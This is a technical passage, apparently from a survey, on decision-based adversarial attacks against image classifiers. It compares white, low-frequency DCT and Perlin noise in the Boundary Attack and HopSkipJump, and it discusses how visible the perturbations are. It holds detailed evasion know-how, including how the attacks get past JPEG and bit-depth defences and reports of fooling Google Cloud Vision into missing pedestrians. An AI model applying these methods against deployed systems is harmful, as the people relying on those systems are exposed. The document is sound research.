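Measurements of human vision mostly show that finer patterns are harder to see than coarse ones at the same strength, which suggests that high frequency is not what makes noise visible. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the faintest contrast that a viewer can detect, and it varies with frequency, measured here in cycles per degree of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language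 Models*, use a standard human curve that peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree and falls on both sides. They give the example of a billboard whose small print becomes illegible as one walks away, because each letter takes up a smaller angle.

Many papers on attacks therefore assume that people can't see high-frequency changes. Liao and colleagues write that human vision is more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports the view that people can't see high-frequency components at all, which would let an attacker hide a perturbation in them. This assumption is nearly the opposite of the complaint that decision-based attacks leave "high-frequency visual artifacts".

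Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so their fine detail is faint, and this can be confused with the eye's weakness at seeing fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs and found that a network could still label more than half of them correctly, although the pictures looked almost blank. They had to amplify what was left before a person could see it. The pictures looked blank partly because the remaining detail was so weak, so noise ten times as strong in the same band may be visible.

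The other difficulty is that the visual angle a pixel covers isn't fixed. A 224-pixel picture that is 10.5 cm wide and viewed from 60 cm away spans 10 degrees. Its finest detail along a row is 112 cycles in 10 degrees, or about 11 cycles per degree, which is past the eye's peak sensitivity but well within what people can see. On a modern screen with 64 pixels per degree, which Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call typical, the same picture shown without enlargement spans only 3.5 degrees.

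| Width of picture | Finest detail (cycles per degree) | Where the eye's peak falls (cycles per image) | Share of white noise's energy at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° | 32 | 14–21 | 1.5% |
| 10° | 11 | 40–60 | 13% |
| 20° | 5.6 | 80–120 | 46% |

The last column shows how much of the noise falls between 4 and 6 cycles per degree. Enlarging the picture from 3.5 to 20 degrees raises that share about thirtyfold without changing any pixel values. The column understates how much of the noise is visible, because the eye also sees patterns outside this peak range, but it correctly shows that enlargement makes the noise easier to see. Noise that is "high-frequency" relative to the picture's grid may be at the frequency the eye sees best when the viewer is close to an enlarged picture.

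The strength of the noise still matters at any viewing size. On an ordinary screen, a change of one grey level near mid-grey alters the light by about 1.7%. When the image spans 10 degrees, the band where the eye is most sensitive holds 13% of the noise's energy, which is about 35% of its amplitude. Noise of 8 grey levels per channel, or 5.4 in brightness, therefore has a contrast of about 3% in that band. People can detect roughly half a percent there in good conditions, so the noise should be easy to see on an even background. Noise of 1.1 grey levels per channel has a spectrum of the same shape, but its contrast in that band is a little under half a percent, at the edge of detection. These figures are approximate, because thresholds for noise differ from those for regular stripes and vary between viewers and screens.

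### A comparison at a fixed limit

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) comes closest to directly comparing coarse and fine perturbations. Guo and colleagues had found that decision-based attacks need fewer queries when they search only coarse patterns. Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the benefit came from using low frequencies or from having fewer dimensions to search.

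They used a gradient-based attack, the Momentum Iterative Method, which had won the attack track of a NeurIPS 2017 competition. At each step they took the DCT of the perturbation, set some of the coefficients to zero and transformed it back. For 299 × 299 pictures they made four kinds of mask:

- a low-frequency mask, which keeps the coarsest $n \times n$ waves
- a high-frequency mask, which keeps only the finest waves
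- a middle mask, which removes equal numbers of coarse and fine waves
- a random mask, which picks rows and columns of the grid at random.

The four masks were built to keep the same number of waves for a given $n$, which ranged from 32 to 256. With $n = 128$, each kept about 18% of the waves. If the masks helped only by reducing the number of dimensions, all four should have helped equally.

The low-frequency mask worked better than the other three in every setting, but it improved on the unmasked attack only against defended classifiers. On an ordinary, undefended network, it made the attack less effective. The main defended classifier was a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacked pictures. Sharma and colleagues also tested the competition's four best defences, which clean up a picture before passing it to such a network. One removes noise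 with a trained filter, one resizes and pads the picture at random, one shifts, shears, zooms and rotates it, and one smooths it. The winning defence added no protection against low-frequency perturbations.

The benefit of limiting the attack to coarse waves also disappeared on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded 54.6% of the time when it could use all the waves, 46.4% when limited to the coarsest 16 × 16, and 26.5% when limited to the coarsest 4 × 4.

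Sharma and colleagues found that perturbations made from the coarsest 128 × 128 waves or fewer were perceptible when each pixel value could change by up to 16 grey levels (written 16/255). They judged perturbations with no frequency mask imperceptible, even at a limit of 32 grey levels. This contradicts the claim that high frequency makes noise visible, but they relied on their own impression of a few attacked pictures and did not test viewers.

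Coarse perturbations might stand out because their energy is concentrated in fewer waves. If two perturbations have the same total energy and one uses only 18% as many waves, each of its waves has 5.5 times the power. With $n = 32$ the factor is 87. The eye also sees these waves more easily, at least in a small picture.

### Why the noise of decision-based attacks is visible anyway

How can unmasked perturbations be invisible at 16 grey levels when people complain about the grain left by decision-based attacks?

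The noise is visible partly because of its amplitude. If no value can change by more than 16, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 16. The Boundary Attack's median perturbations after 1,000 queries are well above that. Gaussian noise also has no hard limit. With a standard deviation of 24 grey levels, about one value in 20 changes by more than 48, which produces conspicuous specks.

Amplitude can't fully explain whether the noise is visible, though. Brendel and colleagues described noise of between 8 and 25 grey levels as slightly noticeable in some of their pictures, yet Sharma and colleagues saw nothing at limits higher than much of that range. Masking could explain some of the disagreement. Logos, which Brendel and colleagues attacked, often have large areas of flat colour, while many ImageNet photographs are full of texture.

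Viewing size could account for more. If a 299-pixel photograph is printed 3 cm wide and read from 45 cm away, it spans a little under 4 degrees. Its finest detail is then at about 39 cycles per degree, where the eye is very insensitive, while the coarsest 32 × 32 waves reach up to about 4 cycles per degree, where the eye is most sensitive. On a screen where the photograph spans 20 degrees, the finest detail is at 7.5 cycles per degree, close to peak sensitivity, and the coarse waves are at 0.8 or below. The ranking of the two perturbations could therefore reverse with the size of the picture. Sharma and colleagues don't report the viewing conditions, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

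Amplitude also seems to explain a disagreement about whether low-frequency perturbations are visible. Maiya and colleagues call them imperceptible on larger datasets, citing their own example pictures, but their main limit for ImageNet was 4 grey levels, a quarter of the limit Sharma and colleagues used. Liao and colleagues found that attacks on the 8 × 8 DCT coefficients left a visible periodic pattern, while attacks on the pixels under the same numerical limit didn't. But the limits weren't equivalent, because a cap of 0.003 on the coefficients allowed pixel values to change by as much as 0.122, or 31 grey levels.

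The usual explanation is partly right. White noise has far more fine detail than a smooth patch of a photograph, so the patch does not hide it. But at a given strength, very fine noise is harder to see than noise near the frequency to which the eye is most sensitive, and noise at any frequency is invisible if it is weak enough.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency by nature?

A separate dispute is over whether the perturbations that fool classifiers most efficiently are mainly high-frequency. According to Yin and colleagues, this is a common hypothesis, and several unsuccessful defences relied on it. These defences compressed images with JPEG, which discards fine detail, in the hope of discarding the attack too. Maiya and colleagues trace the hypothesis to a faulty inference that the perturbations had to be high-frequency because people couldn't see them.

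Most of the evidence comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the classifier's gradient while keeping the perturbation under a size limit. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for an ordinarily trained network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they had proportionally more high-frequency content than a photograph but no more than white noise. When the network was adversarially trained, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

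Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, confirmed the even spread with another gradient-based attack. When they trained the network on blurred pictures, the perturbations were mostly coarse. They also built perturbations against networks that saw only fine detail. As they removed more of the coarse detail, these perturbations became less successful against an ordinary network. They concluded that perturbations confined to high frequencies aren't efficient.

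The gradient's frequencies depend on the data as well as the training. Maiya and colleagues computed the DCT of the gradient for networks under attack. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks it was weighted towards high frequencies, but for ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version with smaller pictures) it was in the low and middle range even before adversarial training. The pattern held for a second type of network, for an L2 limit instead of a maximum-norm limit, and for ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes, so picture size alone doesn't explain it.

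They also trained networks on pictures with some frequencies missing. Removing 90% of the content in the coarsest quarter of the frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A network that depends on coarse patterns to recognise objects is presumably easier to mislead with coarse patterns. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies depend on both the dataset and the network's bias.

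The type of network may also matter. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) heavily blurred attacked pictures, then gradually restored the fine detail. On convolutional networks, the older and more common type, accuracy on CIFAR-10 first rose to about 40% as the objects became recognisable, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the attack returned. On vision transformers, even the heavily blurred attacked pictures caused more errors than equally blurred clean ones. The damage came from middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and from low and middle frequencies on vision transformers.

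In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the power of perturbations rose towards high frequencies in all the ImageNet networks they compared. This seems to support the older view, but white noise would also give a rising curve by their measure. They added up the power of all the waves at each frequency, whatever their orientation, and there are about twice as many waves around 80 cycles per image as around 40.

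A similar problem affects measures that compare the perturbation with the picture's own content. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) splits clean and attacked pictures into frequency bands and treats low similarity within a band as a sign of a large perturbation. At the first split, the perturbation appeared mostly in the high band. After further splits, the least similar bands were the high-frequency parts of lower-frequency bands. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures changes in amplitude as percentages of the original. Photographs have so little power at high frequencies that evenly spread noise would look concentrated there by either measure.

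Comparisons that use the same measure are more informative, and they suggest that a network's reliance on high frequencies depends on its data and training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Shao and colleagues also tested whether this reliance makes a network vulnerable. They trained networks to rely more on low frequencies, but robustness improved only modestly, even though these networks shifted much further toward low frequencies than networks made more robust by other means.

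### What the attack samples and what the classifier responds to

These studies concern the classifier's weak directions, but the spectrum of a finished perturbation also depends on how the attacker built it. Yin and colleagues themselves warn that the statistics of perturbations ultimately depend on the adversary's method.

At each step, PGD with a maximum-norm limit keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the same amount. This turns a smooth wave into a square wave, whose hard edges add many higher frequencies. Maiya and colleagues point out that their maximum-norm perturbations therefore spread beyond the frequency range they had chosen, while their L2 perturbations stay inside it. Some of the fine detail in a maximum-norm perturbation comes from the arithmetic of the attack, not from any particular sensitivity of the classifier.

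*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that shrinks pictures and rebuilds them. The decoder, which turns the code back into a picture, turns changes in the code into smooth patterns, so the perturbations are much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of gradient attacks on the pixels.

In the Boundary Attack, the two influences can be separated, at least while the boundary is nearly flat. The spectrum of the needed part of the perturbation depends on the classifier, and through it on the data and training. Once the starting picture has faded, the leftover part is white whether the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

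Leftover noise from the attacker makes up nearly all of a half-finished perturbation, so the visible grain has that noise's spectrum. The dispute over the nature of adversarial perturbations therefore has almost no bearing on the grain. The classifier's sensitivities shape most of the perturbation only near the end of the walk, when the perturbation may be far too faint to see.

The frequencies a classifier is sensitive to affect how quickly the attack succeeds. If the direction needed on ImageNet is mostly low-frequency, as Maiya and colleagues' results suggest, white noise is a poor way to search for it, because only 1/64 of each draw's energy falls in the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis.

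## Smoother noise: the low-frequency and Perlin-noise versions of the Boundary Attack

In 2018, two groups replaced the Boundary Attack's white noise with smoother noise. Guo and colleagues built theirs from low-frequency cosine waves, and *Guessing Smart* used Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. Both versions need far fewer queries to reach a small perturbation, but neither group tested whether the perturbation is harder for people to see.

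### Drawing noise from the coarse corner of the DCT

Guo and colleagues started from JPEG compression, which discards much of a photograph's fine detail but leaves its objects recognisable. Most of the information that identifies an object must therefore be in the low frequencies. If classifiers have learned to rely on those frequencies, random changes to them should alter the predicted label more often than random changes to all frequencies.

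To draw such a change for a picture of $d \times d$ pixels, the attacker picks a ratio $r$ between 0 and 1, fills the coarsest $rd \times rd$ corner of the DCT grid with random numbers, sets every other coefficient to zero and applies the inverse transform:

$$\tilde{\eta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \text{a draw from } N(0,1) & \text{if } i, j \le rd \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \eta = \text{IDCT}(\tilde{\eta}).$$

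The attacker draws random numbers separately for each colour channel. The perturbations this procedure can produce form the low-frequency subspace. With $d = 224$ and $r = 1/8$, the corner holds 28 × 28 waves per channel, so the attacker draws 2,352 random numbers instead of 150,528. The finest of these waves completes 14 cycles across the picture, so its light and dark bands are 8 pixels wide, and the noise looks like soft blotches instead of single-pixel grain. At $r = 1/32$, the narrowest bands are 32 pixels wide.

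The rest of the step follows the original attack.

### How often coarse noise changes the label

Guo and colleagues first tested the noise without any search. They added random perturbations of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often ResNet-50's label changed. The label changed most often near $r = 1/8$ and least often at $r = 1$, which is ordinary white noise.

Restricting the search could also rule out the best perturbations. To check this, they ran the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack inside the subspace, keeping only the coarse part of the gradient at each step.

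| Ratio $r$ | Dimensions | Average MSE | RMSE in grey levels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

At $r = 1/8$ the attack still always worked, though the perturbation was somewhat larger. At $r = 1/32$ it failed on almost half the pictures.

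The first two rows also allow an estimate of how coarse the needed direction is. Suppose again that the boundary is flat and lies at distance $D$ in the direction $u$. Let $c$ be the length of the part of $u$ that lies inside the subspace. The shortest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the boundary then has length $D/c$, so

$$c^2 = \frac{\text{MSE without the restriction}}{\text{MSE with it}} = \frac{2.78}{6.94} \approx 0.40.$$

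About 40% of the needed direction's energy is in the coarsest 1/64 of the waves, compared with only 1.6% of white noise's energy, so coarse noise is much better aligned with that direction. A random move inside the subspace typically covers $c/\sqrt{2352}$, or 1.3%, of its length in the direction of the boundary, compared with 1/388, or 0.26%, for white noise. In this model, each sideways move with coarse noise therefore goes about five times as far in that direction, though the estimate relies on averages and assumes a flat boundary.

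It may also explain why Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from low frequencies on undefended networks, while Guo and colleagues did. Sharma and colleagues used gradients, which already give the attacker the direction, so restricting the search to low frequencies only removes options. The restriction helps an attacker who has to guess directions because it makes the guesses better.

A more recent test supports the idea that classifiers are more sensitive to low-frequency noise. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* added noise to one frequency at a time in the 8 × 8 blocks of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the classifier's loss, a graded measure of its error, rose. In ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network, the effect declined with oscillations from low to high frequencies. The paper also drew starting noise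 whose strength at each frequency matched the picture's variation at that frequency. Against ResNet-50, this noise reached the boundary at an average L2 norm of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise.

### How many queries the smooth noise saves

Guo and colleagues ran the original Boundary Attack, which uses white noise, and the low-frequency version on ResNet-50 with 1,000 photographs and a limit of 30,000 queries. To reach an MSE of 0.001, or 8 grey levels, the original needed a median of 4,020 queries and the low-frequency version 1,128. To reach a stricter target, an average L2 norm of 6.98 (4.6 grey levels), the original needed an average of 14,217 queries and the low-frequency version 2,926.

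Part of this saving comes from making fewer queries per step, not from the noise. The original attack makes two queries per step, one of which is used to adjust the length of the sideways move. In the low-frequency version, Guo and colleagues fixed that length at 0.2 and dropped the query. The medians therefore correspond to about 2,010 steps for the original and 1,128 for the low-frequency version, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3.6. Guo and colleagues didn't report what happens if the white-noise attack drops the same query.

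The long sideways move also affects how the finished perturbation looks. An untargeted attack starts from static, so the first perturbation is full of fine grain, whatever noise the attacker adds later. If the length of 0.2 is a fraction of the current distance, as in the original attack, each accepted move replaces about 2% of the old direction, and only about 14% of the starting static is left after 100 accepted moves. With moves of 0.01, the static would fade so slowly that even the low-frequency attack would leave mostly white noise.

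The choice of $r$ also affects how fast the attack converges and how small the final perturbation is. Maho and colleagues reason that a smaller subspace should make an attack converge faster, but to a larger final perturbation. Guo and colleagues saw nearly the reverse. With larger ratios, the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, while smaller ratios were slower at first but eventually gave a low MSE. The reason isn't clear. Since the best ratio differed between pictures, they ran the attack at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 in parallel and used a tuning method called Hyperband to drop the worse half of the runs every 500 steps.

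Low-frequency noise also helped natural evolution strategies (NES), a score-based attack that queries copies of the picture with random noise added. In targeted attacks, it reduced the median number of queries NES needed from 22,389 to 12,444.

### JPEG compression and 3-bit colour

Guo and colleagues also tested two defences that clean up a picture before the model classifies it: JPEG compression at quality 75 and reducing each colour value to 3 bits, or eight possible levels. They used pictures that ResNet-50 still labelled correctly after this treatment. The original Boundary Attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without using any knowledge of which defence was in place.

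With JPEG, the frequency of the noise gives a good explanation. JPEG rounds the DCT coefficients of each 8 × 8 block, using larger steps for finer waves. At quality 75, the usual step for brightness is 8 for the coefficient that holds the block's average and about 50 for the finest wave. When the perturbation measures 8 grey levels, a sideways move of length 0.2 changes brightness by about 1.1 levels per pixel. If the noise is white, each coefficient also changes by about 1.1, which rounding usually erases. If the noise is coarse, neighbouring pixels change together, and the block's average coefficient shifts by about 7. Much of this change survives rounding, so the attacker learns something about the boundary from the query.

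Frequency explains less of the 3-bit result. Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value separately, so it doesn't filter out fine detail. The eight allowed values are 36 grey levels apart, so a very short step changes almost none of the rounded values, whether the noise is coarse or fine. The low-frequency attack moved in better directions, but its long fixed step may have mattered as much. Testing white noise with the same step length would separate the two effects.

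### Perlin noise

*Guessing Smart* replaces the Gaussian draw with Perlin noise for a similar reason. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so noise drawn independently for each pixel looks unlike anything in a natural image and is easy for a defence to filter out.

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) classes Perlin noise as lattice gradient noise. To make it, a program lays a coarse, regular grid over the picture, gives each grid point a random slope, or gradient, and blends the slopes from the four corners of each cell into a smooth surface of light and dark. Wider grid spacing gives broader patches. *Guessing Smart* makes each new pattern by shuffling the table of 256 numbers that assigns slopes to grid points. Perlin noise has no sharp cut-off in frequency, but according to *Guessing Smart*, the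 patterns should be very similar to those of Guo and colleagues.

The paper's simplest experiment was a trial entry for the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attacks had 1,000 queries per picture against the five most robust classifiers submitted. The pictures were 64 × 64 pixels with 200 possible labels. The attack guessed perturbations at random on a sphere around the original and shrank the sphere whenever a guess produced a wrong label, without walking along the boundary. The median L2 norm was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, or 26 and 10 grey levels at this picture size. Only the noise differed, so this is cleaner evidence for smooth noise than the comparison of 4,020 and 1,128 queries.

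### The difference mask and the surrogate gradient

*Guessing Smart* also concentrates the noise in certain parts of the picture. In a targeted attack, the starting photograph may already match the original in places, and any noise the attacker adds there will have to come out again later. The attacker therefore multiplies the noise, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the current picture and the original and rescales the result:

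$$M = |x_{\text{current}} - x_{\text{original}}|, \qquad \eta' = \frac{M \odot \eta}{\|M \odot \eta\|}.$$

The attacker recomputes this mask at every step. It is unrelated to visual masking, in which texture hides noise from the eye. In one of the paper's examples, the two photographs have similar backgrounds, and the noise is concentrated on the object in the middle.

The mask's formula has two side effects. A colour value that exactly matches the original gets no more noise, so it stays as it is. The mask also contains the edges of both photographs, and multiplying the smooth Perlin noise by it puts some of those edges into the noise, so the combined attack isn't strictly low-frequency.

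The last change uses a surrogate, another name for the substitute network of a transfer-based attack. The attacker takes the surrogate's gradient, removes the part that points towards or away from the original picture and mixes the rest with the random noise:

$$\eta' = (1 - w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

Both vectors have the same length before mixing. At $w = 0$ the attacker ignores the surrogate, and at $w = 1$ the sideways move follows it completely. The paper recommends values up to 0.5, so that a misleading surrogate slows the attack instead of stopping it. The attacker still sees only labels from the target, but also needs a network trained on a similar task.

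### What each change contributes

*Guessing Smart* tested every combination in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target labels. Each attack started from the target-class validation picture closest to the original. It succeeded if the L2 norm of the perturbation fell below 25.89, or about 13 grey levels for these 299 × 299 pictures.

| Added to the Boundary Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries | Median queries to success |
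|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 17% | 33% | – |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 38% | – |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% | – |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 49% | – |
| Perlin noise | 8% | 31% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Perlin noise and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 60% | 10,277 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% | 5,432 |

Perlin noise helped most. At 15,000 queries, it added 24 percentage points on its own, the mask alone added 11, and the two together added 47, more than the sum of their separate gains.

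The surrogate contributed little. With the other two changes in place, it raised the success rate from 80% to 85% at 15,000 queries but lowered it from 72% to 69% at 10,000, and the median hardly changed. It was a weak surrogate, since attacked pictures made directly from its gradients fooled Inception-v3 only 9% of the time. The surrogate helped more in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, where it was a pair of networks, one of them adversarially trained. Perlin noise reduced the median L2 norm of targeted attacks there from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogate reduced it to 9.5. The entry came second in the targeted track, although 9.5 is still 22 grey levels at that picture size.

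Both groups also attacked the 2018 version of Google Cloud Vision, an online image-labelling service. Guo and colleagues changed the top label of a dog picture from "dog breed" to "close-up", and after 1,000 queries they considered the perturbation reasonably unobtrusive. The white-noise attack hadn't reduced the perturbation to their target size after 8,000. *Guessing Smart* got the service to label a person as a bear after 346 queries and to stop reporting pedestrians in a street scene after 1,000. The paper describes the noise in the first of these pictures as still visible but small enough to fool an unsuspecting person. The groups tested a few hand-picked images, and the results don't show how current services would respond.

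### Later tests of low-frequency search

Low-frequency noise soon became a standard part of other attacks. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which uses a classifier's scores, still draws its noise from the corner that Guo and colleagues described, with $r = 1/4$ and 9,408 dimensions. Many decision-based attacks also use low-frequency subspaces to estimate the boundary's direction.

But the benefit depends on how the attacker builds the subspace. Maho and colleagues compared several ways of building it in SurFree, an attack that picks a random direction and searches along an arc between the current perturbation and that direction. They attacked ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet images and measured the average L2 norm of the perturbation after 1,000 queries. Drawing directions over all pixels gave 17.2. Keeping only the lowest-frequency half of the full-image DCT coefficients improved this slightly, to 15.4, but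 keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter worsened it to 21.2.

Applying the DCT to 8 × 8 blocks worked much better. The average was 10.7 with half the coefficients and 9.9 with a quarter. The two versions that keep a quarter have the same number of dimensions, so that can't explain why one left a perturbation twice as large as the other. Maho and colleagues prefer blocks because they locate a pattern better in space as well as in frequency. However, each block gets its own random pattern, which can leave sharp seams where blocks meet, so the most efficient noise in their test was not the smoothest.

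In *Triangle Attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report a seemingly much larger benefit from searching low frequencies. Their attack uses the geometry of a triangle formed by the original picture, the current attacked picture and the next one. On ResNet-18, with 1,000 queries and a limit of 2.55 grey levels, it succeeded on 3.0% of pictures when searching over pixels and 51.5% when searching over the lowest 10% of frequencies.

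Low frequencies probably explain less than half of that gap, because the attack already succeeded 25.5% of the time when it could use all frequencies. The full DCT preserves lengths and angles, so a search in fully random directions would do equally well in pixel or DCT coordinates. But the directions in this attack have a dimension of only three, which seems to mean that each involves three coefficients. In pixel coordinates that would change three colour values, and in DCT coordinates it would change three waves that cover the whole picture. The rise from 25.5% to 51.5% is the fairer measure of what low frequencies add.

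### Colour patches instead of grain

When the network was undefended, Guo and colleagues saw no difference between the original and attacked pictures with either kind of noise. The perturbations were larger against the JPEG and 3-bit colour defences, and there their attack left patches of colour whose width depended on the ratio Hyperband chose.

The patches are coloured because each channel gets its own random draw, so one area may gain red while it loses green. White noise has independent channels too, but the eye sees fine colour detail poorly and blends neighbouring specks, which it can't do with patches 8 or 32 pixels wide.

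At equal size, smooth noise may well be more visible than high-frequency noise. Sharma and colleagues could see low-frequency perturbations at a size limit where they couldn't see unrestricted ones. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, write that people can easily see the perturbations of both Guo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues, even when the norm is small. In Deng and Karam's own attack, low-frequency changes mostly appeared as colour artefacts, while middle and high frequencies produced textures that were harder to see. They judged this from example pictures and didn't test it on viewers. Some attacks designed to be invisible therefore avoid coarse changes. *DASH* (2025) describes one, SSAH, that penalises low-frequency changes.

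Photographs may, however, hide low-frequency noise better, because most of their power is at coarse scales. For a photograph whose power follows the $1/f^2$ rule, noise of 8 grey levels confined to the $r = 1/8$ corner is 72 times weaker than the photograph at 4 cycles per image and about 6 times weaker at 14. These ratios are averages over the whole picture, and this masking wouldn't help in a clear sky or on a plain wall.

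L2 and MSE, the size measures that both groups used, can't show whether white or smooth noise is easier to see, because they give both the same value when their energy is equal. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem by scaling three perturbations to the same L2 norm. A small, concentrated patch was the easiest to see. They proposed dividing the L2 norm by the number of changed points. This distinguishes a patch from noise spread over the picture, but not white noise from smooth noise, since both change nearly every pixel.

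SSIM could even rank types of noise in the wrong order. In a patch of blank sky, white noise of 8 grey levels scores about 0.47, while noise of equal strength scores about 0.8 at $r = 1/8$ and 0.98 at $r = 1/32$ with the standard window. The score rises as the patches of noise get wider because broad patches mostly shift the average brightness within a window, which SSIM barely penalises.

In practice, the attacker has a fixed number of queries, and the smooth attack leaves a smaller perturbation within that limit. Its median perturbation in Guo and colleagues' test was 8 grey levels after about 1,100 queries, while the original Boundary Attack still had medians of 24 and 31 after 1,000 queries in two other tests on ResNet-50. White noise of 24 to 31 levels contains only 3 to 4 levels of coarse pattern, because one eighth of its amplitude is at the lowest frequencies, whereas all 8 levels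 of the smooth noise are coarse. Switching to smooth noise therefore removes much of the fine grain but at least doubles the coarse part. The smooth version would probably look cleaner in an enlarged picture, but its noise might be more noticeable in a thumbnail.

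## Attacks that estimate the boundary's direction: HopSkipJump, QEBA and CGBA

The Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses those failures. If a small random change restores the correct label, the opposite change probably leads towards a wrong one. An attacker who combines many such results can estimate which way the boundary faces and step in that direction. But the estimate is almost entirely noise, so each step adds noise to the image.

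### One round of HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump starts as the Boundary Attack does, from a noisy picture or, in a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class. Let $R$ be the current distance from the original and $t$ the number of the round. In each round the attacker does the following:

1. Search the straight line between the current picture and the original by repeated halving, and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
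2. Add $B$ small random changes, called probes, to this boundary picture one at a time, and query each result. Give probe $z_b$ the sign $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct, then take the average $g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi_b z_b$.
3. Move a distance $R/\sqrt{t}$ in the direction of $g$. If that brings back the correct label, halve the step until it doesn't.

The average $g$ estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The average reverses the sign of each probe that lands on the correctly labelled side, so these probes also point towards the wrong labels. The next round's search then pulls the picture back towards the original.

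The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label is usually more common among the probes. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average sign from every sign, which makes the estimate less variable. They use $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$. Each line search takes about 26 more queries at the precision they recommend, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

### How much of the estimate is noise

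If the boundary is flat near the picture and has unit normal $u$, the label depends only on whether the probe $z_b$ points towards or away from $u$, so $\phi_b$ is the sign of $u \cdot z_b$. We draw each probe from a Gaussian in $n$ dimensions. HopSkipJump scales its probes to a fixed length, which makes almost no difference in this many dimensions.

Along the normal, each probe contributes $\phi_b (u \cdot z_b) = |u \cdot z_b|$. This is never negative and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. In the other $n-1$ directions the sign has nothing to do with the probe's value, so the contributions partly cancel and the average has variance $1/B$ in each. Together these directions have an expected squared length of $(n-1)/B$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

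$$\cos(g, u) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + (n-1)/B}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}} \quad \text{for } B \ll n.$$

With 100 probes and $n = 150{,}528$, the cosine between the estimate and the normal is 0.021. Its square, 0.0004, is the share of the estimate's energy that lies along the normal, and the other 99.96% is random.

The estimated direction improves slowly as the attacker adds probes. To reach a cosine of just 0.5 with the true direction, the attacker would need about 79,000 probes in a single round. *GeoDA* gives a bound on the error of a sampled average, and the bound's leading term likewise shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of samples.

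The attacker can instead reduce $n$. Suppose the probes come only from the coarsest 56 × 56 waves of each colour channel, a low-frequency subspace of 9,408 dimensions, and that this subspace contains the normal. The same formula then gives a cosine of 0.082 for 100 probes, four times the full-space value. The estimate is still 99.3% random, but the random part now contains only low frequencies.

### How the estimate turns into visible grain

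The probes are far too faint to see. Chen and colleagues set their length to the current distance divided by the number of values, so at a distance of 10 a probe changes a typical value by 0.00004 grey levels. (A classifier that rounds its input to whole grey levels would give nearly all probes this small the same label, so the attacker would need much larger ones.) The noise becomes visible because the attacker stretches the averaged direction into a long step.

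In the first round, the step along the estimated direction is as long as the whole perturbation. It is also nearly at right angles to the perturbation, as a random direction almost always is, so the new estimate supplies half of the perturbation's energy after the step. If the attacker never has to halve a step, the estimate in round $t$ supplies $1/(t+1)$ of the energy after that round, and the starting picture accounts for only a sixth after five rounds.

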